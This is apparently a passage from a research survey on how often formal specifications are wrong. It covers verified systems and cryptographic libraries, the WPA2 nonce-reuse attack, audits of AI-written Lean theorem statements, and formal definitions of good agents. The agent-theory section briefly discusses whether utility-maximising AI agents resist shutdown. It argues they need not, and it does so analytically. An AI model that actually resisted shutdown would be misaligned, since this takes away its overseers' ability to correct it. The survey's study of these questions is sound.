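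The 150 bugs are therefore errors that verification caught. They suggest that a first draft by experts can contain many mistakes, but they don't show how many remained. The proof would still have succeeded if all three levels had handled a request in the same undesirable way without breaking an invariant.

### A proof that covered too little of Wi-Fi

The WPA2 security protocol protects most Wi-Fi connections. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on an encryption key. In 2005, researchers published proof sketches for the core of this handshake and judged it secure. Others had proved the security of one of the encryption methods that use the key. But in 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could break WPA2 without guessing the password.

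Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, explain the attack. Each encrypted packet uses the key together with a number, called a nonce, that should never occur twice with the same key. The attack makes the laptop repeat these numbers:

1. The router sends the third message of the handshake. The laptop installs the key, sets the nonce to 0 and sends the fourth message as confirmation.
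2. The attacker blocks the confirmation. Meanwhile, the laptop starts sending encrypted data, and the nonce rises with each packet.
3. The router receives no confirmation, so it sends the third message again.
4. The laptop installs the same key again and resets the nonce to 0. Its next packets repeat nonces that it has already used, which allows the attacker to decrypt data.

The attacker never needs to learn the key, so a proof that the key stays secret does not rule out the attack. The vulnerability comes from how the handshake and the encryption interact. The earlier proofs treated the two separately, so they were wrongly scoped in the terms used here.

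The standards body IEEE changed the protocol, but in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants that got around the change. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model detailed enough to contain the attacks. It includes repeated messages, a power-saving mode that had enabled some of the variants, and an attacker who can exploit a repeated nonce. They checked that the model reproduced the known attacks without countermeasures, then proved that with suitable countermeasures the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. Reproducing known attacks helps check the model's scope, but it can't reveal an undiscovered interaction that the model leaves out.

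### Verified cryptographic libraries

Some of the most recent evidence about specification errors comes from encryption software, which has become a common use of verification. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, describes nine years of experience with HACL*, a library that Firefox and Linux use. A compiler generates the library's C and assembly code from 245,000 lines of verified code in the language F*. In that time, the project twice found errors in the high-level specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code.

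The two HACL* cases are important because the team had to change the code. Verified code had evidently been following a wrong specification.

Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library from his company, Cryspen. On the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reported three such bugs ("CE Labs" is Symbolic Software's name for Cryspen). The two companies are in an open dispute about how Cryspen handled earlier reports, but readers can check the technical claims against the code excerpts.

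Two of the errors are in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is designed to resist quantum computers. One step converts a compressed number x back to its original scale by computing 3329·x/2ᵈ, where d is the number of bits in the compressed form, and rounding to the nearest integer. A common way to do this is to add half the divisor to the numerator, divide, and round down. The divisor is 2ᵈ, so the specification should add 2ᵈ⁻¹, but it always adds 1,664, which is correct for the reverse operation, where the divisor is 3,329.

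With d = 1, the specification therefore converts 0 to 832 instead of 0. A natural sanity check is that decompressing zero gives zero, and testing this at d = 1 would have exposed the error. At d = 11, the same test would have passed, because the wrong formula gives the correct answer for about two thirds of inputs, including 0. Symbolic Software's statement that the specification is wrong for every input at all five settings that ML-KEM uses is therefore not quite right.

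The other specification error is in encryption. ML-KEM represents polynomials in two ways, as a list of coefficients and in a transformed version that makes multiplication faster. The specification adds a transformed polynomial to untransformed ones without first converting it back. The decryption specification, 30 lines further down, includes the conversion. A test that encrypted a message according to the specification and then decrypted it should have failed.

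The third error is a false lemma, which states that a function producing 12-bit numbers only produces numbers that fit in one bit. Somebody apparently copied the lemma from a one-bit version and did not update it.

Both errors were wrong formulas in the specification, present since it was first written in August 2024. The code was correct. A full proof attempt would have failed at these points and alerted the developers. But according to Symbolic Software, the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, while the project's documentation listed the modules as verified. The case is therefore better evidence about unchecked proofs than about errors that survive a proof.

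*Verification Theatre* (2026), by Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, reports a total of 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code. The other four were the three described above and a wrong specification of multiplication in a digital signature scheme. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differed in how well they documented what they had verified and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

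### Where the errors were

The table lists errors in specifications, models and assumptions from these cases. It leaves out bugs in verification tools and ordinary coding mistakes in unverified parts.

| System | Flaw | Place | Effect on the running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Repeated requests may take effect more than once | Main specification | None; the code removed duplicates anyway |
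| Chapar | An assertion repeats its own condition | Specification of an example client | None |
| Chapar | The proof assumes a reliable network | Assumption about the shim layer | Clients could read stale or inconsistent data |
| CompCert | No limit on a number in an instruction | Model of the PowerPC processor | The assembler rejected the code |
| CompCert | Overwritten registers missing from the description | Model of the target language | Not reported |
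| seL4 | About 150 bugs | Abstract specification | The team corrected them during the proof |
| WPA2 | Separate proofs for the handshake and encryption | Scope of the models | Attackers could decrypt data |
| HACL* | Two errors in nine years | High-level specifications | The team had to change the code |
| libcrux | Wrong rounding constant; missing conversion | Specification of ML-KEM | None; the code was correct |

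In IronFleet, Chapar's client and libcrux, the specification was wrong but the system still ran correctly, so random testing of the kind that Yang and colleagues did could not have found the errors. To find them, somebody had to read the specification, prove something about it or deliberately break the code. Studies that only test running systems will therefore tend to underestimate how often specifications are wrong.

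### What an error rate could mean

The rate of specification errors could mean the share of properties that are wrong, the share of systems with at least one wrong property, or the share of discovered bugs that are in specifications. These measures can differ widely on the same evidence.

The third figure, the share of errors that were in specifications, is the easiest to calculate. It is 2 out of 16 (about 13 per cent) for Fonseca and colleagues, 3 out of 13 (23 per cent) for Kobeissi if the false lemma counts as an error in a proof, and about 150 out of 460 (33 per cent) in NICTA's tally for seL4. But this share depends as much on the rest of the system as on the specification. If Chapar's developers had written better network code, Fonseca and colleagues would have found fewer bugs in total, and specifications would have accounted for a larger share of them without being any worse.

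Counting by system avoids that problem, but the sample is very small. Two of the three distributed systems had a specification error. Even if the three had been chosen at random from verified systems, which they were not, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 9 to 99 per cent. Counting by system also gives one faulty assertion in an example program the same weight as a gap in the main guarantee.

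The share of wrong properties is probably the most useful figure for someone about to write a specification, but Fonseca and colleagues do not report how many properties the three systems had. In studies that do report the share, it ranges from about 20 per cent, in IBM's first runs, to about half a per cent, in the requirements at Bosch, and each check could detect only some kinds of error. Missing requirements are also hard to include in this share because they are not on the list of properties. The number of properties also depends on style, since an author can write "p and q always hold" as one property or two.

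People also disagree about what counts as a specification error. If IronFleet's developers are right that their specification never guaranteed that duplicates would be handled, the figure for the distributed systems falls to 1 out of 15. But a specification includes assumptions about the system's surroundings, and Fonseca and colleagues trace all 11 shim bugs to a mismatch between the assumptions behind the proved code and the shim's behavior. Counting every mismatch of this kind as a specification error would raise the figure to 13 out of 16. It is often unclear which side of a mismatch is at fault. For the network bugs, Chapar's developers suggested both changing the code, for example by adding acknowledgements, and changing the model to allow messages to arrive out of order.

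The searches also differed in thoroughness. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs found depends both on how reliable a system is, including how much earlier testing has hardened it, and on how clever and thorough the search was. Yang and colleagues used years of computing time, Fonseca and colleagues spent months reading and testing, and Symbolic Software says that finding its three errors took "one fork and a careful read". HACL*'s two errors come from the project's own recollection rather than a systematic search. These counts therefore don't show that one project's specifications are better than another's.

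The stage at which errors are counted also matters. The seL4 team counted errors it corrected while working toward a proof, and IBM's figure also comes from early in the work. The errors in IronFleet and HACL* remained after a proof was complete. If most errors are found during verification, a high rate in first drafts and a low rate in finished systems could both be correct.

A better estimate would require researchers to choose the systems before knowing whether they contained errors, count the requirements in each and search every system in the same way. They would also need to estimate how many errors the search missed, for example by planting known errors in the specifications and seeing how many the reviewers caught. Fonseca and colleagues cross-checked the three systems against each other to make their search more systematic, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell how many bugs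 remain.

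## How often are formal statements wrong when AI writes them, and which checks catch it?

Until recently, a machine-checked proof of a major theorem took experts months or years, which gave them plenty of time to notice a mistake in the formal statement. AI systems now produce such proofs in bulk. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) lists the year's main events. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Translating the proof into Lean took another 17 hours. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers at once, many with Lean proofs.

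Because Lean checks the steps of these proofs, people mainly have to check the statements. A theorem's formal statement plays the same role as a chip's specification, and it is faithful if it means the same as the informal theorem. Four days after the October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

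### What a Lean proof leaves to the reader

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of an easy mistake in a formal statement. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean, for all natural numbers a, b and c, gives a false statement, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although no proof of it can exist.

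Anyone who tried to prove that version would soon discover the mistake, but mistakes that make a statement easier to prove don't come to light this way. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 (13 per cent) whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so the 13 per cent shows how often readers would be misled if they took "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked the main result. It is not a rate of translation errors.

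*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller mismatch in the same collection. One paper requires a geometric object to be two-dimensional, but the Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

Buzzard thinks that a Lean expert can usually judge a statement by reading it. This is much harder when the statement depends on definitions missing from Mathlib, Lean's human-reviewed library. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom recently used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its Lean theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked how these lines define the sporadic groups,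 the exceptional entries in the list. He thinks the strongest evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem.

This is good evidence because mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true and very hard to prove. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and no proof could succeed. But the argument does not rule out errors that make the statement easier to prove. If the statement requires only that every finite simple group be on the list, it would still be true if the list had a spurious extra entry or the definition of "simple" excluded some groups. The argument is also weaker for open problems, because nobody knows whether the correct statement is true or how hard it should be to prove.

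### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean code, finds that the two often differ, and concludes that the Lean code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. For example, Lemma 8.6 of the written proof bounds a function using four additional derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker.

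That conclusion concerns the written proof and doesn't cast doubt on the formal theorem. Lean checked the theorem using its own chain of lemmas, and the weaker lemma was enough to prove it. A mismatch in a lemma also doesn't show that the final statement is unfaithful, since a proof can take a different route to the same theorem.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that uses a language model to judge whether a Lean statement matches the one in the paper it formalizes, and a separate program to search the Lean code for gaps in the proof. The model can therefore misjudge how faithful a statement is, but it can't make an unproved result count as proved.

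A Lean theorem can also differ from the published one by assuming more. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) comes with a partial Lean version of its proof about a class of curved spaces. The Lean version takes up to 17 results from the literature as explicit hypotheses, so Lean checks only the reasoning from them to the conclusion. This is a reasonable way to save work if the hypotheses are right. If someone misstated one of them and made it false, the Lean theorem could hold vacuously.

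Readers can miss such assumptions when an AI system adds them without comment. *Paper2Lean* (2026) reports a case in which the generated statement assumed two facts that the original proof derives, which can make the formal theorem strictly weaker than the published one. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that lists each Lean hypothesis next to the matching assumption in the paper and marks those the paper leaves implicit. The paper's author can then confirm them one by one without reading the proof.

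### Error rates for people and for AI

Many of the statements that researchers use to test AI provers are wrong, including ones that people wrote. In *Ground False*, An, Min and colleagues (2026) audited 367 statements from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate exercises translated into Lean. They combined attempts to prove or refute the statements in Lean with a language model's judgement and human review. They found that 204 statements (56 per cent) did not match their exercises, including 104 (28 per cent) that were mathematically false. In six other benchmarks checked the same way, the share that did not match ranged from 4.8 to 60 per cent, which they attribute mainly to how carefully each benchmark's creators had worked.

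Careful experts do much better but still make mistakes. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months manually translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal into formal statements. The team, which included specialists in several fields, reviewed every statement in depth and then had AI models search for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements (22 per cent), which the team confirmed and corrected before release.

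In another 7 cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption and was false as written. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound that contains a logarithm. In an extreme case the logarithm is 0, which makes the bound 0, although the quantity it is supposed to bound is positive. Experts would recognise that the theorem isn't meant for this case, but the Lean statement has to exclude it explicitly. No further errors have been found since release, and by October 2026 AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 statements, so at least those 40 are not false.

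Browning and colleagues also report 511 merged corrections to Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of 3,604 formal statements. That is about one correction for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed more than one.

AI's error rate depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) judged only 1,142 of 3,752 translations of ProofNet exercises by the language models of the time (30 per cent) equivalent to the original text. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to write specifications for 581 competitive programming problems. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8 per cent right. Other leading models got 51 to 58 per cent right, and often failed on problems for which they could write correct code.

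*AuXSpec* shows how many errors remain after automatic checks. Its AI-written specifications had passed test cases and a review by language models. Each had two versions, one for proofs and one for running tests, and researchers then tried to prove that the two agreed. These attempts revealed errors in 31 of 3,037 problems (1 per cent). But when experts read 300 of the problems in full, they found errors in 21 (7 per cent), including the nine cases described earlier in which both versions shared the same mistake.

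| Formal statements | Written by | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 367 ProofNet exercises | People | 56% |
| 50 theorems from the *Annals* | People, before the AI audit | 22% |
| 3,752 translations of ProofNet exercises | AI models of 2024 | 70% |
| 581 specifications for competition problems | The best model in Verus-SpecGym | 22% |
| 300 problems in *AuXSpec* | AI, after tests and AI review | 7% |

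These figures can't be used to compare people with AI, because the tasks and the searches for errors differ. The *Annals* theorems are research mathematics, whereas the competition problems are short and come with many tests. The *AuXSpec* figure also includes errors in any part of a problem's file, such as the program. Still, the table gives little reason to think that a statement is safe from error because a person wrote it. The models in the third row are also long out of date.

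Qiu and colleagues collected 197 statements from Lean projects, and 110 of them were unfaithful. They looked for candidates in the projects' revision histories, where corrections are easy to find, so this proportion is not an error rate.

### Typical errors

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the common mistakes in AI-written specifications with the task of finding the first position of a number k in a sorted list, or returning −1 if k is not there. A specification has a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs, and each can be too strict or too loose.

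| Part of the specification | Too strict | Too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Forbids lists that contain a number twice | Allows unsorted lists |
| Outputs | Never accepts −1 | Accepts any position of k, not just the first |

A loose condition on outputs lets a wrong program pass, while a loose condition on inputs makes a correct program fail, because the program must then handle unsorted lists too. A strict condition on inputs is more dangerous than a loose one, because the proof no longer covers lists with repeated numbers, which users will supply.

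Lean's conventions for arithmetic cause further errors. Lean assigns a value to every expression, including those that mathematicians leave undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. A formula that looks right on the page can therefore mean something else in Lean. For *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) wrote programs that search for such patterns and ran them on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The programs reported 4,833 possible faults, with machine-checked evidence for 398 of them, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. The variants share many problems, so these totals do not give an error rate.

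Sometimes a formal statement is wrong because it copies an error from its English source. One benchmark problem asks for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Setting u = y − 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, which leads to the formula u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The English text swaps u and x, and the Lean version copies the mistake and also never defines u.

A statement can be nearly empty even if its hypotheses are consistent. Qiu and colleagues describe an example from the history of a Lean project on statistical learning. The theorem concerns a sequence of random gains, like those of a gambler in a fair game. Before each round the expected gain is zero, and the gambler learns the actual gain only after playing. The first Lean version required the gain to be known before the round. A gain that is already known equals its expected value, so the theorem covered only sequences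 in which every gain is zero. The developers later corrected it in a change titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS".

### Translating a statement back without seeing the original

The simplest automatic check is to ask a language model whether the formal statement matches the informal requirement. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model used this way missed 26 per cent of the faulty specifications that their tests caught. Their tests included "hacks", which are inputs that competitors designed to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed errors that the official tests missed.

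Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) suspect in *claimcheck* that the requirement influences how a model interprets the formal text. For example, a model that has just been given "sort a list" might take a specification to describe sorting even if it requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would also meet that specification.

Their tool, claimcheck, therefore divides the work between two models. The first translates the formal text into plain English without access to the requirement. The second compares this translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. In the first model's translation, the result contains every element except the last, and the second model's comparison shows that the specification removes an element from the wrong end.

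Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four languages. The pairs include 182 Dafny specifications that don't match their requirements because someone altered either the specification or the English. All 182 pass verification, so verification could not help to find any of these errors. Because the collection was designed this way, the number doesn't show how common such errors are. About a third of the full set consists of formal texts rewritten without changing their meaning, so that a model can't score well just by noticing edits.

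The main measure averages the share of faithful texts that the tool accepts and the share of faulty texts that it rejects. A single model given both texts scored 80 to 84 per cent, depending on the language, and claimcheck scored 88 to 93 per cent. Part of the gain came from better instructions. When the single model received the same list of harmless rewrites and typical errors as claimcheck's second model, claimcheck's advantage fell to between 4.2 and 6.0 points.

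Most of the improvement in the average came from accepting more faithful texts. For Lean, claimcheck was worse at keeping wrong statements out. It rejected 88.4 per cent of faulty statements, compared with 95.9 per cent for the better-instructed single model, so nearly three times as many faulty statements got through.

Hiding the requirement from the translator seems to help. When Amster and colleagues showed it to the translator, the share of faulty texts the tool rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. But the benefit of translating back may not last as models improve. In a version of the tool whose second model also saw the formal text, the weakest models gained up to 27 points over a single model, while the strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gained almost nothing over a single call with the better instructions. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, with an older model,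 in which translating back did worse than asking directly. All their test cases are short, so the results don't show how well the method works for a theorem that depends on thousands of lines of definitions.

The best evidence for longer contexts comes from Qiu and colleagues, who gave each model the relevant definitions from the surrounding project. The most accurate of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7 per cent of the statements correctly. Another OpenAI model proposed the reference labels and a person decided the uncertain cases, so errors shared by the two models could have raised this score.

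### Adding numerical tests and a test for empty proofs

Mechanical checks can catch errors that language models overlook. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combine three checks while translating a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean:

- Language models compare the Lean statement with the source, both directly and by translating it back.
- A program evaluates both sides of the formula at sample points, where this is possible.
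- Once there is a proof, a program tests whether the theorem holds vacuously.

A statement passes only if none of the checks raises an objection.

One reason for the third check was a theorem about the zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral. The source lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane, where both coordinates are positive, in order of increasing distance from the origin. The Lean version instead required their horizontal coordinates to increase. No list can satisfy this:

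1. Far along the list, the zeros come arbitrarily close to the horizontal axis.
2. The function has a mirror symmetry that swaps the two coordinates, so each of these zeros has a partner arbitrarily close to the vertical axis.
3. Some partner therefore has a smaller horizontal coordinate than the first zero on the list. But the list must contain every zero, and the first one must have the smallest horizontal coordinate.

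The theorem therefore holds vacuously, and its Lean proof is valid. Translating the statement back did not reveal the problem, and every other method that Mei and Douglas compared accepted it.

To detect such cases, Mei and Douglas replace the theorem's conclusion with a new symbol that has no defined meaning and rerun the proof. A normal proof should now fail, because nothing is known about the symbol. If the proof still works, it never depended on what the theorem claims, most likely because it derived a contradiction from the hypotheses. The vacuity checks for temporal logic and for Certora's rules work much the same way.

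The test examines only one proof. If that proof reaches the stated conclusion without using the contradiction, it will fail with the new symbol, and the theorem will pass the test even though its hypotheses are impossible to satisfy. The gambling theorem would probably pass too, because a gambler who never wins or loses anything meets its hypotheses.

The numerical check found a different kind of error, in which the Lean version was a faithful translation of a false statement. All the language models accepted it. The statement was about power series and required a single constant C to work in a whole family of bounds. For the exponential function, one of these bounds reduces to |z| ≤ C|z|², so C must be at least 1/|z|, and no constant is large enough as z approaches 0.

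Mei and Douglas measured the share of accepted statements that were wrong according to existing labels, and compared their method with a single judgement by GPT-5.5.

| Dataset | Wrong among accepted, three checks | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Correct but flagged, three checks | Correct but flagged, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate problems | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
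| ProofNet | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The share of wrong statements among those accepted depends on how many were wrong to begin with, so the same checks would produce a lower share in a collection with fewer errors. In the first dataset, 289 of 471 statements were wrong, some of them because Mei and Douglas had deliberately altered them, and 5 of the 289 passed the checks. The method also had an advantage on this dataset because its designers had developed it on similar material. On the other two datasets, the test with the new symbol could not run because the statements had no proofs.

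The drawback is that the checks also flag many statements labeled correct, though some of those statements are defective. Among the graduate problems, the checks flagged about 94 such statements, and experts found defects in 61 of them. In 43 of those 61, the fault was in the source. The numerical check was especially reliable. It flagged 41 graduate problems labeled correct, and all 41 were defective. Mei and Douglas also ran their method on 617 statements from six research projects and confirmed 205 defects, mostly in the translation.

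### Errors that only an outside reference revealed

In security software, a standard and other people's programs can serve as an independent check. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The verifier proved all 49,280 conditions the code had to meet, yet the collection contained errors.

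One mistake was in FrodoKEM, which is, like ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, but the agent's code always stored two bits of the message in each number, which is right only for the smallest size. Every proof succeeded, and so did the official tests for the smallest size. Only the official tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. For FrodoKEM, however, the specification was too weak rather than wrong in what it required. The agents had proved only that the program could not fail while running, for example by reading outside an array, and not that it computed the right result.

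The agent made another error in its version of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, by swapping two inputs in the calculation of the encryption keys. All the proofs succeeded again, and the opening exchange between the two computers appeared to work because it did not use those keys. But when Philipp's team connected the program to OpenSSH, a widely used independent version, the first encrypted message came out wrong. Philipp warns that an agent's tests can repeat the mistake in its code, whereas OpenSSH's developers had read the standard for themselves.

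## Which formal definitions of a good or safe agent are satisfied trivially?

Philipp's team could see that something was wrong by connecting its SSH program to OpenSSH, but definitions of an ideal agent usually have no running system to test them against. Researchers state a condition and then prove that some agent meets it, or prove what follows for any agent that does. Such a theorem is empty if every agent meets the condition, because meeting it then shows nothing about an agent. It is also empty if no agent can meet it, which is the counterpart of antecedent failure in a hardware property. Both problems have occurred in the theory of agents, with conditions that look demanding.

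In all the definitions in this section, the agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule, possibly random, that determines what the agent receives after each history. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

### Pareto optimality

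AIXI is a theoretical agent, defined by Marcus Hutter, that is meant to act well without knowing its environment. It gives a positive weight to every computable environment (roughly, every environment that a program could simulate) and follows the policy with the highest weighted average value. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proved that such a policy is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy has at least as high a value in every environment and a higher value in at least one. Because every weight is positive, a policy that did would also have a higher weighted average, but AIXI's policy already has the highest. Hutter presented Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

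Pareto optimality is useful as a necessary condition only if some agents fail it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that none do when the set of environments includes all computable ones. Even a policy of never doing anything is Pareto optimal, and so is one that seeks as little reward as possible. A policy would fail only if some rival did at least as well in every environment and better in one. The proof rules this out by constructing what Leike and Hutter call a buddy environment, in which the policy gets more reward than the rival.

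1. The two policies must act differently at some point. Take the shortest history that both could produce and after which they make different choices that affect their value.
2. Build an environment that replays the observations and rewards of that history and then checks the next action. If it is the original policy's action, every later reward is 1. Otherwise, every later reward is 0.
3. This environment is computable even if the policy is not, because a program needs to store only one finite history and one action.
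4. The original policy has a higher value than the rival in this environment, so the rival is not at least as good in every environment.

A buddy environment for the policy of never doing anything could give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing at the first step, and a reward of 0 forever to any other agent.

Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still true, but every other policy is Pareto optimal too. As with vacuity in a hardware model, this result depends on what the set contains. If the set held only two environments, and pressing a green button gave more reward than pressing a red one in both, always pressing red would not be Pareto optimal. But the condition can be trivial even when the set is not enormous. Leike and Hutter note that their buddy environments need only finitely many internal states, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves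 the result for a smaller class of computable environments.

Comparing the weighted averages themselves instead would make the ranking depend on the weights. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some choice of weights gives it nearly the highest possible score. They put most of the weight on an environment in which any departure from the policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. Every computable policy therefore scores well under some weights, so a useful theorem needs an argument for the particular weights it uses.

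Leike and Hutter reviewed several such conditions for the set of all computable environments:

| Condition on a policy | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Has the highest value in the true environment | The designer must know the true environment in advance |
| Is Pareto optimal | Every policy meets it |
| Has the highest weighted average value | The result depends on the weights |
| Approaches the best possible value in every environment | No policy meets it |
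| Approaches the best possible value on average over time | AIXI does not meet it; a policy that explores more does, at great risk |

### Maximising some utility function

Many arguments about advanced AI assume that it will maximise expected utility. Support for this comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If the preferences satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. One axiom, transitivity, rules out circular preferences. Someone who would pay to swap cash for a car, the car for a holiday and the holiday for cash could keep making these swaps indefinitely, paying each time.

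Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, in the sense of maximising expected utility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function. Grace (2021) notes that others had observed this before, and gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground.

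The function is easy to write down if its outcomes are whole histories of actions and observations. For a policy π and a history h, let

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would take at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1 in any environment, and no history has a utility above 1, so π maximises expected utility. Like the proof about Pareto optimality, this proof uses the policy to construct something the definition leaves open, in this case a utility function rather than an environment.

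All four agents in the shutdown example are therefore utility maximisers, including the one that halts when the human presses the button. So it is false that every utility maximiser resists shutdown, and any theorem that holds for all utility maximisers holds for all policies. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly correct, although the issue is more complex than he suggests.

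The axioms of the 1944 theorem rule out some preferences, including the circular ones above. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves the theorem in Lean for any finite set of outcomes, such as a car, cash and a vacation. But the proof does not determine what should count as an outcome. The circle disappears if "the car when the alternative was cash" and "the car when the alternative was a vacation" are different outcomes. It also disappears if each outcome is a whole history, because a history includes every offer the agent has received.

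One reply is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* assumes that each action leads to one known state and that only the final state has value. Suppose a robot starts in either the kitchen or the garage and can carry a parcel to the office or the shop. Its policy is to go to the office from the kitchen and to the shop from the garage. If only the parcel's final location counts, the choice in the kitchen is optimal only if the office is worth at least as much as the shop, and the choice in the garage only if the shop is worth at least as much as the office. The policy is therefore optimal only if the two are worth the same. If utility could also depend on the actions taken, a function that gives value only to these two choices would make the policy optimal again.

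Even with this restriction, a function that values all final states equally makes every policy optimal, so the definition needs a further clause to exclude ties. The restriction also leaves out things people care about, such as whether the agent lied on the way to the final state. A theorem about agents that value final states applies to an AI system only if the system is such an agent. Systems that developers train to achieve results may well be, but showing this requires evidence about their training.

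Another reply is to limit the utility function's complexity. U contains a complete description of π, so it is about as complicated as the policy. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two actions and sees one of two signals after each. It can face 1,048,575 situations (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹), so it has 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵ possible policies. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ utility functions can be described in at most 1,000 bits. If each has a single best policy in the agent's environment, almost every policy maximises none of them.

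A limit on complexity makes the condition nontrivial, but the twitching creature still satisfies it, because "always twitch" is a short rule and a function that rewards following it is just as short.

### Regret when a mistake is permanent

A stricter condition uses an agent's regret in an environment, which is the value of the best policy for that environment minus the value of the agent's own policy. Picking the best policy might require knowing the environment in advance, so an agent that has to learn will usually have some regret. The hope is that if it plans far enough ahead, its regret will be close to 0 in every environment it might face.

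Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives two environments in which no agent can achieve this. Both offer the actions a and b.

- In environment A, the agent receives 1 each time it takes a. If it ever takes b, it receives 0 forever, whatever it does next.
- In environment B, the two actions are swapped.

The best policy has a value of 1 in each environment. Before its first action, the agent has no information about which environment it is in, so it starts with a with the same probability p in both. In environment A, the agent's value is at most p, so its regret is at least 1 − p. In environment B, its regret is at least p. These lower bounds add up to 1, so the regret is at least 1/2 in at least one environment, however long the agent has to learn.

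No policy has low regret in every environment in a set that includes this pair. A definition that required a competent agent to have low regret in every computable environment would therefore be unsatisfiable.

Some theorists therefore assume that the environment has no traps, which are states that permanently prevent the agent from doing well. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or redefine regret. The new definition compares the agent in each episode with the best policy starting from the state the agent has already reached.

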